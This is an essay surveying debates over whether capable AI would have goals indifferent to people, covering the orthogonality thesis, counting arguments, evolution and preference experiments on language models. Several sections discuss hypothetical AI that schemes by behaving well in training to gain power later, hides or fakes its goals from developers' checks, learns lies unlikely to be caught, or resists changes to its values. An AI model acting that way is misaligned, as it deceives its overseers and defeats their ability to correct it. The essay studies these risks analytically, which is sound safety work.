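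Suppose we want an agent that makes as many paperclips as possible while believing that 4 is a prime number. This goal specifies what the agent must believe as well as what it must bring about, and the false belief will interfere with making paperclips. Because a prime number has no factors except 1 and itself, the agent would have to conclude that four paperclips can't be arranged in two rows of two, even while looking at them arranged that way. It could avoid such mistakes by never using the belief, but then it would hardly count as believing it.

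Yudkowsky's orthogonality thesis doesn't cover goals that require an agent to think in a particular way rather than just achieve a result. An agent could want to *say* that 4 is prime, or to persuade others of it, because those are results. The thesis therefore allows strange goals, but not a superb reasoner that relies on arbitrary false beliefs. This matters for moral realism because a realist may regard "paperclips matter more than people" as a false belief.

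### Whether goals stay put as thinking improves

The workshop example assumes that we can change the evaluator and leave everything else alone. Taylor argues that the parts of real minds are not so easy to separate. She rejects the strong orthogonality thesis, but she also rejects the opposite view that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence grows, which she calls the diagonality thesis. Her own view, the obliqueness thesis, is that greater intelligence tends to change what agents want without making them all want the same thing.

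Taylor also argues that a goal depends on a picture of the world, and that intelligence changes the picture. In the eighteenth century, many chemists thought that things burn by releasing a substance called phlogiston. If an agent of that period wanted as much phlogiston as possible and then learned that there is no such substance, it might start to want fuel, or fire, or nothing at all, and its old goal wouldn't determine which. Paperclips do exist, but Taylor thinks they matter most to minds of about human level, and become a less natural thing to want as an agent comes to understand the world in other terms. She knows of no satisfactory way to carry a goal over from an old picture of the world to a new one.

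She also argues that intelligence makes agents more consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a penny each time to swap their drink for one they prefer. After three swaps they have the drink they started with and are three pennies poorer. Agents that reason well tend to get rid of such cycles, so we can infer something from an agent's intelligence about the form of its preferences, but not their content. A paperclip maximiser's preferences are already consistent, so this pressure wouldn't change them.

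A third argument is that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. Recall the woman who was choosing between two beaches. She gave the coast road an even chance of being open and counted minutes in the water, which gave the near beach a score of 20 and the far one 30. Suppose her sister thinks the road is open with probability 0.75. The sister also has peculiar tastes. A minute of swimming is worth only two-thirds as much to her on days when the road is open, and twice as much on days when it is closed. Her scores are:

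near beach: 0.75 × 13⅓ + 0.25 × 40 = 20

far beach: 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 0 = 30

The sisters have different beliefs and values, yet their scores are identical and they make the same choice. Taylor reasons that if we can redescribe a difference in values as a difference in beliefs, and intelligence clearly changes beliefs, then it probably changes values too. She considers this weaker than her argument about consistency. It does show that an observer can't always tell an agent's beliefs from its values by its behaviour. But a mind can still have separate parts, as the workshop planner does, even if nobody can identify them from outside.

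She can use the same argument to answer the story about the aliens. The people in it still want what they always wanted, and make paperclips because of a strange belief about who will pay. As they became more intelligent, they would revise their views about which aliens were honest and what would count as a paperclip, so their behaviour would change.

These arguments seriously weaken the strong form of the thesis, especially for minds like ours, in which reflection and language keep changing what people want. They are much less reassuring about paperclippers. Taylor denies that her view makes superintelligent machines morally good or moral realism true. Her very rough intuition is that intelligence and values are three degrees away from the diagonal, though she admits that it is unclear what question this answers. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai replied that a superintelligence's values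 matter as much as ever, as long as superintelligences don't all end up with the same values and people could share only some of the values they end up with.

### A pull towards power

The British philosopher Nick Land believes that agents' goals change in a particular direction. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, defends a version of this view. It argues that agents first want survival, resources and greater ability as means to other ends, but under selection they come to want them for their own sake. Above all, they come to want intelligence, because it improves every other means.

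The essay grants that a brilliant paperclipper is possible, but disputes that it would do well among rivals. It argues that the paperclipper must keep translating between its best physics and the everyday idea of a bent wire, go on caring about paperclips after discovering that an accident of training gave it the goal, and refuse changes to its motives that would make it more competitive. A rival that wants intelligence for its own sake does not face these difficulties.

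How much this matters depends on the size of the burden. Suppose a paperclipper grows by 9.9 per cent a year and a rival that starts at the same size grows by 10 per cent. After a thousand years, the rival is about two and a half times as big. That advantage could decide a war, but the rival would take a long time to crowd out the paperclipper through growth alone.

The paperclipper can also reduce the burden by postponing its paperclips. Yudkowsky points out that it can do science now in order to make more paperclips later. If it stores its definition of a paperclip and spends a thousand years growing, it behaves almost exactly like a rival that values intelligence for its own sake, so selection barely favours one over the other. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a paperclipper could do this, but doubts that its goal would survive so much reflection and rebuilding.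 Bostrom allows that an agent may delete part of its goals if storing or processing that part takes too many resources for the difference it is likely to make. But a definition of a paperclip takes little space to store, and it specifies everything this agent wants.

Human history gives the essay some support, since goals do seem to broaden in minds like ours. Evolution gave people a taste for status and for exploring the next valley, and their descendants built rockets and the Large Hadron Collider. But people still want food and sex, as the essay acknowledges, and nobody has been able to rewrite their own motives freely, so we don't know which motives people would keep if they could choose.

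The hardest case for the essay is an agent with a foolish goal that wins early and has no rivals left to select against it. The essay replies that the winner would still need intelligence to watch for threats, repair itself and police its own descendants. That is true, but the agent could need intelligence without wanting it for its own sake. The essay says its argument would also be weaker if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets while their understanding of the world changed.

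Even if all of this is right, the essay states that no love for humans follows from its argument. An agent that wants ever more intelligence and gives nobody else any weight is still an indifferent optimiser. Whether to call it a paperclipper depends on whether what it makes is worth anything to others. The essay suggests it might be, since growing minds could produce new kinds of understanding and beauty. People who value minds as such may prefer that future to one full of paperclips, but anyone in the agent's way would be just as unsafe.

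### Values that arrive with knowledge

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) offers a more hopeful reason to doubt that goals and intelligence can vary independently. No agent can examine everything it might do. In chess, about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns give 30⁶⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. An agent needs a sense of what is relevant before it starts to calculate, and living things get that sense from their values. Animals notice food and danger because those matter to their survival.

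Heylighen argues that large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn what is relevant from human writing. They learn to continue a text plausibly, and because most authors write things their readers find acceptable, the plausible continuation tends to be both decent and well informed. He thinks a model asked to design an extremely efficient paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because that is so remote from any plan people would accept. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models.

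This is a plausible account of how knowledge and values can arise together, but it doesn't show that they have to. Chess programs face the same 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, and they beat the best human players with an evaluator that scores only the game. They also need a way to judge what is relevant to winning, but a programmer who wanted a program that was good at losing could make it judge what is relevant to losing instead.

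Heylighen notes that rules of thumb from one kind of problem often fail in another, so an agent in the open world would need a much richer sense of relevance than a chess program has. A paperclipper could learn that sense of relevance from human writing. Con artists, for example, pay close attention to what their victims care about because it is relevant to getting their money.

His own recommendations also suggest that the link between what a system knows and what it wants is loose. He wants developers to train models to refuse requests for bombs, blackmail notes and the like, and he accepts that users may find ways round this training. If learning how to make a bomb reliably made a model unwilling to help a bomber, developers wouldn't need to teach the refusal separately. So he predicts that systems will tend towards care, but only if they learn from people in a certain way, and only to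 the extent that what they learn continues to guide their behaviour.

### Whether a good reasoner would discover what is right

Moral realists have a different reason for hope. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants, a machine far better than we are at discovering facts may discover those too, and stop making paperclips.

Bostrom defines intelligence in a way that avoids this argument. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pleasure and pain on every day except future Tuesdays. When he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day, although he minds the agony as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man may still be an excellent planner. In the same way, a machine could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty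 is needed to grasp moral facts.

He also doesn't rely on David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Even if Hume was wrong, and believing that something is good can by itself make an agent pursue it, a strong enough desire for paperclips might outweigh that belief, or an extremely intelligent machine might never form it.

This protects the thesis, but it shows only that a brilliant planner *could* lack moral insight. A realist can reply that in practice the planners clever enough to worry about will have it. A machine that takes over the world would have to be good at reasoning in general, including about mathematics and what is possible, which it could not learn from observation alone. It would be odd if such a machine failed to grasp only the badness of pain. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving offspring, yet people use their intelligence to question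 the desires that evolution gave them. The realist need not claim that superintelligent machines will certainly be good, only that we should not take the clever paperclipper for granted.

Carlsmith thinks the realists who disagree most substantially with Yudkowsky are the non-naturalists, who believe that moral facts are objective but lie outside nature. He poses them a dilemma about how anybody could know such facts.

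Perhaps moral facts have no influence on anything in nature, including minds. In that case people got their moral intuitions from evolution and upbringing alone, and those intuitions would be right only by luck. Paperclippers would have their own guesses about the moral facts, and we would have no grounds for trusting ours more than theirs.

Perhaps moral facts do reach our minds, through reason. Then we can know them, as the villagers could know the vault's temperature if someone ran a thermometer into it. But anyone else with a good thermometer should get the same reading. This kind of realism predicts that aliens and AIs will agree with us about morality once we are all clever enough, just as we expect them to agree with us about mathematics. Carlsmith thinks that realists who officially deny that moral facts affect our minds keep slipping into this second view, for example when they talk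 about "recognising" reasons. He also notes that few realists would rely on a chatbot's reasoning to make it behave well instead of training it to do so.

### Whether morality converges as mathematics does

Realists can use the comparison with mathematics to respond to the dilemma. Numbers don't cause anything either, yet people know that 7 × 8 is 56.

Agents learn arithmetic partly because mistakes in it get in the way of their goals. A shepherd who miscounts loses sheep, and an engineer who multiplies badly may lose a bridge. This is true whatever an agent wants, so we can expect aliens and AIs to do arithmetic as we do. Moral mistakes don't get in the way of every agent's goals. A paperclipper that sees nothing wrong with pain can still build a sound bridge. Others might punish it for being cruel, but that would only teach it to avoid punishment.

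Mathematicians also agree about results that have no practical use, because they follow one another's arguments. Moral arguments can seem to work the same way. Once someone points out that Tuesday is a day like any other, not caring about what happens on Tuesdays seems arbitrary. A moral realist can say the same about not caring about other people, whose pain differs from mine only in being theirs. Taylor thinks more intelligent agents notice more symmetries like this and adjust their values to fit. She believes some views about value that seem strange at first are more popular among people who have thought hard about them.

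But mathematicians mostly agree about which conclusions follow from which assumptions. In Euclid's geometry, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and in hyperbolic geometry they add up to less. A good mathematician doesn't have to decide which set of assumptions is true. Similarly, all clever agents might agree about what follows *if* pain matters, even if some of them don't care about pain. The man who ignores future Tuesdays can follow every step of an argument that assumes all days matter equally, without sharing that assumption.

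Some mathematical questions also stay open however long anyone thinks. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some statements it can neither prove nor refute. Taylor discusses logical induction, a method by which a computer assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it reasons. Even after unlimited reasoning, it can give these undecidable statements any probabilities that are consistent with the others it assigns.

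There is also little sign that intelligence has made people agree about values. Armstrong contrasts the humanitarian Darwin with the vindictive Newton, and includes the Japanese military scientist Shirō Ishii among those who did genuine evil. A list of famous names is weak evidence, because it doesn't show how common each type is, and the gap between an average person and Newton may be tiny compared with the gap between Newton and a superintelligence. But moral agreement among people is also weak evidence that intelligence makes values converge, because people share bodies, emotions and a long history as well as reason, and any of these might explain why they agree.

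### Knowing what is right and not caring

Many realists prefer a middle position, on which a machine might learn what is right and still not do it, just as people often agree that they ought to give more money to charity but don't. Carlsmith thinks this position is delicate, because moral facts must influence our beliefs enough for us to know about them, but influence our motives so little that being intelligent doesn't make anyone good.

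The position seems coherent, but it gives up the hope that made realism relevant to paperclippers. Carlsmith finds it hard to distinguish from Yudkowsky's own view once its claims about a realm beyond nature are removed. Everyone in the debate expects a superintelligence to know what people mean by "good" and what a complete moral philosophy would contain, but a paperclipper with that knowledge would still want to make paperclips.

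The comfort would return only if truly understanding what is right motivated anyone who understood it. Yudkowsky calls this view "universalist moral internalism" and says that orthogonality flatly contradicts it. Suppose the paperclipper can predict everything people will say and think about right and wrong, and can build a shell around a star to collect its light. A defender of the view can insist that it still doesn't *truly* understand what is right, but this lack of understanding wouldn't make the machine any less powerful.

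Armstrong adds that if reason led every superintelligence to the same goals, it would have to do so even when the designers foresaw this and tried everything to prevent it. A realist might accept that, because no designer, however determined, could build a superb reasoner that relied on 4 being prime. If "paperclips matter more than people" is false in the same way, no superb reasoner could keep believing it.

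But the workshop planner never believed that paperclips were worth making. It had a table of correct predictions about steel wire and an evaluator that counted paperclips, so it would carry on making them even if we corrected every false belief it had. This is the weak point in the comparison between a bad goal and a mathematical mistake. A realist who wants to repair the comparison has to show that a capable agent cannot act on a goal without also holding some view about what is worth doing.

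Some agents do hold such views and act on them. Carlsmith imagines a paperclipper that asks itself, "granted that I want to make paperclips, what should I actually do?" An agent that asks this and cares about the answer could be persuaded to stop wanting paperclips, and greater intelligence might help it find the argument for doing so. Bostrom likewise allows that an agent could have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Whether a machine starts out with such a goal depends on how people made it.

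## Goals produced by training

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing a list of goals into them. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values called parameters, and give it a task. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent then changes the parameters a little at a time, in whatever direction improves the network's score. At the end, the developers know how the system behaved in the cases they scored, but not what goals it has, if any.

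So a capable system *might* come out of training without caring about anyone. The third premise of the case for expecting paperclippers is the stronger claim that this outcome is likely unless developers take special care. Some people defend the premise by counting possible goals, and others by pointing to human evolution or to the way planning works.

### Counting goals

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out a counting argument for expecting schemers, which are AIs that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins during each episode, the stretch of activity scored in training. The system might do well because it wants gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. These are all fairly specific goals. But a system that wanted as many paperclips as possible over all time might also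 collect the coins if it understood that it was in training and expected good behaviour to bring it power later. So might a system that wanted staples or happiness. Far more goals lead to high scores through scheming than in any other way, so, other things being equal, we should expect a schemer.

Anyone who accepts the argument about schemers has much the same reason to expect paperclippers, because few possible long-term goals give any weight to people. But a schemer might want power to make everyone happy, in which case it isn't a paperclipper, and a system that wants only its reward is an indifferent optimiser even if it never schemes.

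This "strict" version treats training as a lottery in which every individual goal has the same chance. Carlsmith doesn't rely on it. He compares it to guessing where Bob had dinner by counting the restaurants in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob much prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters.

Training can also favour non-scheming goals when they are vastly outnumbered. Carlsmith uses a made-up ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of training can halve that ratio, 100 steps are enough to even it out, and he thinks that training a very large model may well take more than a million. The calculation is reassuring only if the steps select against scheming. They might, because a schemer has to spend effort working out when to behave well, which could lower its score.

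He is persuaded by a less precise version of the argument: many different goals would lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is good reason to think that training avoids it. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a somewhat better than human-level system that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and has gone through ordinary training on long, varied tasks. He says that this number is a gut estimate.

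### What counting predicts about addition

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would have predicted that neural networks don't work. Their example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions (10,000 × 10,000) and 19,999 possible answers, and the training set contained 992 questions. Any table of answers that gets those 992 right fits the training data perfectly, whatever it gives for the other 99,999,008. There are 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 such tables, and only one gets every answer right.

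Networks trained this way correctly answer questions they have never seen. Someone who counted tables would instead expect them to overfit, getting the training questions right and failing on new ones. Such networks can overfit, and Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some to do well on the training cases and badly on others. Some of these did no better than chance on new cases. Ordinary training passed close to bad networks like these but ended at one that was right 98.5 per cent of the time.

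Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Carlsmith accepts that, before anyone had tried training networks, his hazy argument would have given overfitting a substantial probability. He thinks that estimate would have been reasonable at the time, and that learning it was wrong tells us little about scheming until someone says what training favours and why schemers lack it. Belrose and Pope do suggest, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only a little when the input does, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it sees a chance to escape.

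Defenders of counting also object that the addition example counts tables of answers when it should count programs, because a network is more like a program that produces a table. A program for addition takes a few lines, while Belrose and Pope calculate that an arbitrary table would take about 179 megabytes to specify. A short program leaves more of the available space unused, and the unused part can contain anything, so a short program comes in far more versions than a long one. Someone who counts programs should therefore expect the network to learn to add.

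Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a comment on their essay and argued that counting programs still gives a pessimistic answer about goals. A program that specifies "The goal is helpfulness" is longer than one that takes as its goal whatever happens to be in the computer's memory. Training can catch a program that adds wrongly, because it gives wrong answers, but not a schemer, because a capable enough agent with any goal can give the right answers until it has power. Byrnes agrees that counting provides negligible evidence if, for other reasons, systems that understand their situation and scheme are not a realistic prospect.

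The disagreement therefore depends on whether a network can already scheme when it acquires its goals. If it can't, training can correct many bad goals, since they lead to bad behaviour. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which another comment cites, a program trained on a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to fix this. If a network can already scheme when it acquires a lasting goal, corrections like this may only teach it to hide the goal.

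### How the answer depends on what we count

Suppose a hospital trains a machine to hand out medicine, and sixteen goals would each explain its good behaviour. One is for the patients to be well. The other fifteen, such as emptying pill bottles or filling in charts, include no concern for patients.

If we count goals and treat them all equally, the machine has a 1 in 16 chance of caring.

We could instead weight programs by simplicity. A common rule gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its weight. The machine already needs a concept of health to do its job, so suppose making health the goal takes only 10 bits, while specifying each of the fifteen other goals takes 14. The caring goal then has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, slightly more than the other fifteen's combined weight of 15 × 2⁻¹⁴.

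We could instead count parameter settings. Suppose the network has 20 parameters, each of which is either on or off. The caring goal fixes 10 of them and leaves the other 10 free, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings produce it. Each of the 15 uncaring goals fixes 14 and leaves 6 free, so 64 settings produce each one and 960 produce any of them. The caring goal still has more settings, which agrees with weighting by simplicity. But a network could encode one goal in several ways. If every uncaring goal has four separate encodings and the caring goal has only one, the uncaring goals have 3,840 settings in total, more than the caring goal's 1,024.

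The table shows the results, with the simplicity weights multiplied by 2²⁰ to make them easier to compare.

| What we count | Caring goal | Fifteen uncaring goals | Chance of caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 1 | 15 | 6% |
| Programs weighted by simplicity | 1,024 | 960 | 52% |
| Parameter settings | 1,024 | 3,840 | 21% |

All these numbers are invented, and small changes to them can change the result a lot. If the caring goal took 14 bits and the others took 10, weighting by simplicity would give the machine a 1 in 241 chance of caring. Training also moves from each parameter setting to a nearby one with a better score, rather than drawing settings at random, so even a correct count would be only a rough guide.

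*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares this problem to Bertrand's paradox. In the paradox, we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is undefined until we specify how the line is chosen. It is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random radius and then a random point on it as the line's midpoint, and 1/4 if we choose the midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle.

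One reader replied that almost any way of measuring the possible goals makes friendly ones rare, unless somebody builds friendliness into the measure. The author agreed that counting provides some evidence, but drew a comparison with legs. Hardly any of the DNA strings that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet legs are common among clever animals because evolution selects for them. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to make training select for care in the same way.

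### Whether there is a goal to count

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained system has a precise inner goal. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies. In the frog's pond, small black dots in the air are nearly always flies, so natural selection can't favour a frog that wants flies over one that wants black dots. Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think he was wrong to assume there must be a fact about which one the frog wants. In their view, describing a system's goals is a way of summarising its behaviour, and training only has to produce good behaviour in the situations the system is likely to meet.

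This is a reasonable view of frogs and of many AI systems, but some agents represent their goals and use them to plan. Someone who buys a plane ticket to New York because she wants to go there has a goal that explains the purchase. The workshop planner with the replaceable evaluator also has a goal in this sense.

Belrose and Pope consider a planner that works for a hospital and chooses whichever plan looks least likely to end in a malpractice suit. They argue that searching through more plans would lead it to exploit flaws in its scoring, for example by telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate, rather than to blackmail anyone. They may be right about scheming, but patients would still go without their operations, so a system can be indifferent to people without having any grand ambition.

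### What evolution produced

Human evolution is a selection process that produced agents with goals. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to argue that AIs trained by anything like present methods would have preferences very different from ours, and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, much as training favours parameters that score well. But few people want as many descendants as possible. They want things like sweet food, sex and company, which used to lead to descendants fairly reliably. People now use artificial sweeteners and contraceptives to get sweetness without the calories and sex without pregnancy. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but hardly any men do this, even those who understand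 evolution well.

Human evolution is good evidence that a process can select hard for one thing and produce agents who want another. It is weaker evidence for paperclippers, because people came to want, among other things, their children and friends to do well. Someone who valued only copies of genes might regard a happy, childless world as paperclips in the wide sense, but the people in it would still care about one another.

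Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers an extended metaphor instead of a testable theory. Other critics deny that humans are a failure by evolution's standard. In the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, one participant gives a typical species of great ape a score of 1 and calculates that humans score more than 10,000. His opponent answers that people obviously don't spread their genes as much as they could, and that they often know this and don't mind.

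Both claims can be true, because the first is about how well human motives have served reproduction so far and the second is about what people do when they have more choice. The second is more relevant to a capable AI, which would have options it never had in training. But the first shows that agents can want something other than what a process selects for and still serve that target well for a very long time.

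Training also differs from evolution in ways that may make it easier to control. Natural selection acts on genes, which help build a brain that then learns for decades, and its only feedback is the number of descendants. If a human generation lasts 25 years, our species has had about 12,000 generations in its 300,000 years. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself, perhaps a million times, using detailed information about how each parameter affected the score.

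Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution had no simple way to make them want it. A language model, however, learns from human writing what people mean by kindness and honesty. Carlsmith points out that models will need such concepts whether or not they are schemers, so a developer might only have to connect an existing concept to the model's motives.

Developers can also look ahead, as dog breeders do when they keep the gentlest puppies. They can test a system and retrain it if they notice a bad tendency. This is an advantage over evolution, but they can only correct what they notice. A system that understood its training might work out which behaviours the developers were checking and fake good ones, which a dog can't do with its breeder.

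### Planning and imitation

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, starts with what an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could do instead of counting the goals it might have. Suppose an AI can found and run innovative companies for years, or invent new fields of science. Acting at random would almost never achieve this, so the AI must have some way of finding the right actions. Byrnes thinks that, in practice, it must either imitate skilled humans or be what he calls a consequentialist, which has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them.

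He expects consequentialist AIs to be ruthless by default, because the point of the search is to find whatever works. Developers who reward a system for keeping someone happy may get one that drugs that person. Punishing a system for lying may teach it only to avoid getting caught. Suppose a lie gains 5 points and the trainers deduct 100 whenever they catch one. If they catch one lie in ten, lying loses 5 points on average (5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5), so the system learns to be truthful. But a lie they would catch only once in a hundred times gains 4 points on average (5 − 0.01 × 100 = 4), so the system learns to tell lies of that kind.

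Byrnes does not expect today's large language models to be ruthless, because they get nearly all their abilities by imitating human writing, and most people are not ruthless. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training reinforces those that score well. Byrnes thinks this adds little to what the models can do, but one reader objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, and that older papers may be weak evidence about newer models.

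Byrnes thinks humans are consequentialists too. Our ancestors had no examples of science or industry to copy, and they invented both by wanting things and working out how to get them. Evolution also gave us social instincts, which is why we are not all ruthless. Byrnes hopes programmers will do something similar for AI, but he thinks nobody yet knows how. He can therefore accept human kindness as proof that a capable planner can care about others, and still deny that this will happen unless somebody arranges it.

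He expects superintelligence to be ruthless by default, whether or not it is built from language models. If language models go on getting their abilities from imitation, he argues, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and developers will eventually build a superintelligence in some other way. Language models will get far beyond human knowledge only if someone turns them into powerful consequentialists.

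To show what imitation lacks, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for thousands of years, then checking whether they have invented new sciences, as humans did. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, or their mistakes would pile up. Byrnes argues that the choice would have to depend on the results the ideas produced, and that the influence of the original human writing would fade as the models learned more.

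Four months later, Byrnes (2026), in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, contrasted Yudkowsky and Soares with almost everyone who studies language models. The latter vary in how much they worry about scheming, and those who do worry tend to expect it to come from competition, careless programmers or bad actors rather than from the lack of a known way to prevent it. Byrnes still holds that careful thought about superintelligence gives good reasons to expect it to be ruthless. If his earlier argument is right, the two sides disagree partly because one is thinking about superintelligence and the other about the models it can study now.

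The optimists' best answer is a third possibility, in which a system starts as an imitation of decent people, becomes a powerful planner, and keeps its character. According to *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, this looks promising because "helpful" and "harmless" seem to be real features of the characters a language model can adopt, and developers can select for them with perhaps a few dozen examples. The essay is nevertheless sceptical that this will work for superintelligence. One reader of Byrnes's essay thought the approach would more likely than not produce nice AIs, but he was less sure about superintelligence.

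The strongest part of this answer is its explanation of how a planner could learn from results without becoming ruthless. A woman who starts a company to make cheap hearing aids learns from its profits how to run it better. If she finds that the most profitable thing is to sell bad hearing aids to confused old people, she can judge this by the values she began with, see that it defeats her purpose, and refuse to do it.

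Byrnes replies that open-ended learning needs some fixed standard of success, and that the system will gradually come to pursue that standard instead of its original values. If each round of learning preserved 99 per cent of those values' influence, less than 1 per cent would remain after 500 rounds (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). But if the system uses its values to decide what to learn, as the woman does, their influence need not shrink. So the argument depends on whether developers can build a system that learns this way and is still inventive enough to compete with one that optimises only for that standard.

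### What reflection does to mixed motives

A system trained on many tasks might end up with the mix of conflicting motives that Soares expects, and what it finally pursued would then depend on how it resolved those conflicts.

Suppose a machine has to decide what to do with a valley where people live. It can leave the village alone, build a factory there or build a telescope there. Training has given it three equally strong motives, which rank the options differently:

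| Motive | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants people to be well | Village | Factory | Telescope |
| Wants to get work done | Factory | Telescope | Village |
| Wants to learn | Telescope | Village | Factory |

The machine compares two options at a time and keeps the one that two of its three motives favour. The village beats the factory, the factory beats the telescope, and the telescope beats the village. The same motives can therefore lead to any of the three results, depending only on the order of comparison. If the machine starts with the village and the factory, the village wins but then loses to the telescope, so the machine builds the telescope. If it starts with the factory and the telescope, it spares the village. If it starts with the telescope and the village, it builds the factory.

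Yudkowsky argues that nothing outside the machine will correct a wrong goal. If the machine had false beliefs about steel, a telescope it built would collapse, but if it settles on the wrong goal, the telescope may work perfectly and the machine will have no reason to think anything has gone wrong.

He is right about the physical world, but people can correct a bad goal for as long as they are able to inspect the machine and retrain it. If the machine does most of its reflecting after that, only its own motives can object to the result. (Carlsmith has the same worry about human beings, whose values might also come apart on reflection.)

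But a result that depends on small details can still be a caring one. The machine in the valley has some concern for people, which can influence how it reflects as well as what it decides. Before choosing an order in which to compare the options, it might ask the villagers what they want, or put off any decision it couldn't reverse. Its wish to get work done would instead push it to settle the question quickly and start building.

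## Evidence from existing AI systems

The machine in the valley is imaginary, but researchers have recently run many experiments on real language models that bear on what training puts into a system. Their results are easiest to understand in light of three competing views of what a trained system is.

An existing AI system might be one of three kinds of agent. An alien maximiser has a single stable goal that humans would find worthless, and it behaves well only while that serves the goal. A score-seeker pursues whatever its training rewarded, such as passing tests, and will cheat if cheating scores better. An imitator plays a character it learned from human writing, usually a helpful assistant. If something changes that character, the imitator's behaviour should change in many ways at once.

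Alien maximisers and score-seekers are both indifferent optimisers. An imitator treats people as well or as badly as the character it imitates would. A real system could also be a mixture of these, so it is useful to ask which results each picture explains poorly.

### Whether a model's choices fit one utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

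They then looked for a utility function that would predict the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for wavering. The chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its average. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, property rights have 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the parrot Φ(1) ≈ 84 per cent of the time. If a model's preferences are a jumble, no set of numbers will predict its choices well.

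A single utility function predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and those choices contained fewer cycles like the one with tea, coffee and cocoa. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. In answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

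Larger models do have something like consistent preferences, as the alien-maximiser picture predicts. But a doctor who always puts her patients first has consistent preferences too, and the content of the models' preferences fits that picture less well. OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These preferences are disturbing, but unlike a paperclipper's, they give some weight to human lives.

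The models' preferences also became more alike as the models got larger. If goals came from quirks in each model's training, we would expect them to differ from model to model. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because they learned from much the same text, which is what we would expect of models that imitate their training text.

One result does support the view of models as maximisers. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, as we would expect from Bostrom's argument about changes of goal. But people don't usually want to lose their deepest values either, so a model that imitates people might give the same answers. Mazeika and colleagues add that the result does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

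The study's main limitation is that it relies on stated preferences. A model could rank 500 outcomes consistently because it has learned which answers sound sensible, but the ranking might have no effect on how it carries out tasks.

### Whether errors point in one direction

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how models fail instead of what they say they want. An AI that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time it tries a task. An AI that is a "hot mess" should go wrong in different directions. They separate the two with a standard formula:

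error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by average squared error. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 14 every time has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its error is 4² + 0 = 16 and its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6, 14, 6 and 14 is right on average, so its bias is 0, its error of 16 is all variance, and its incoherence is 1.

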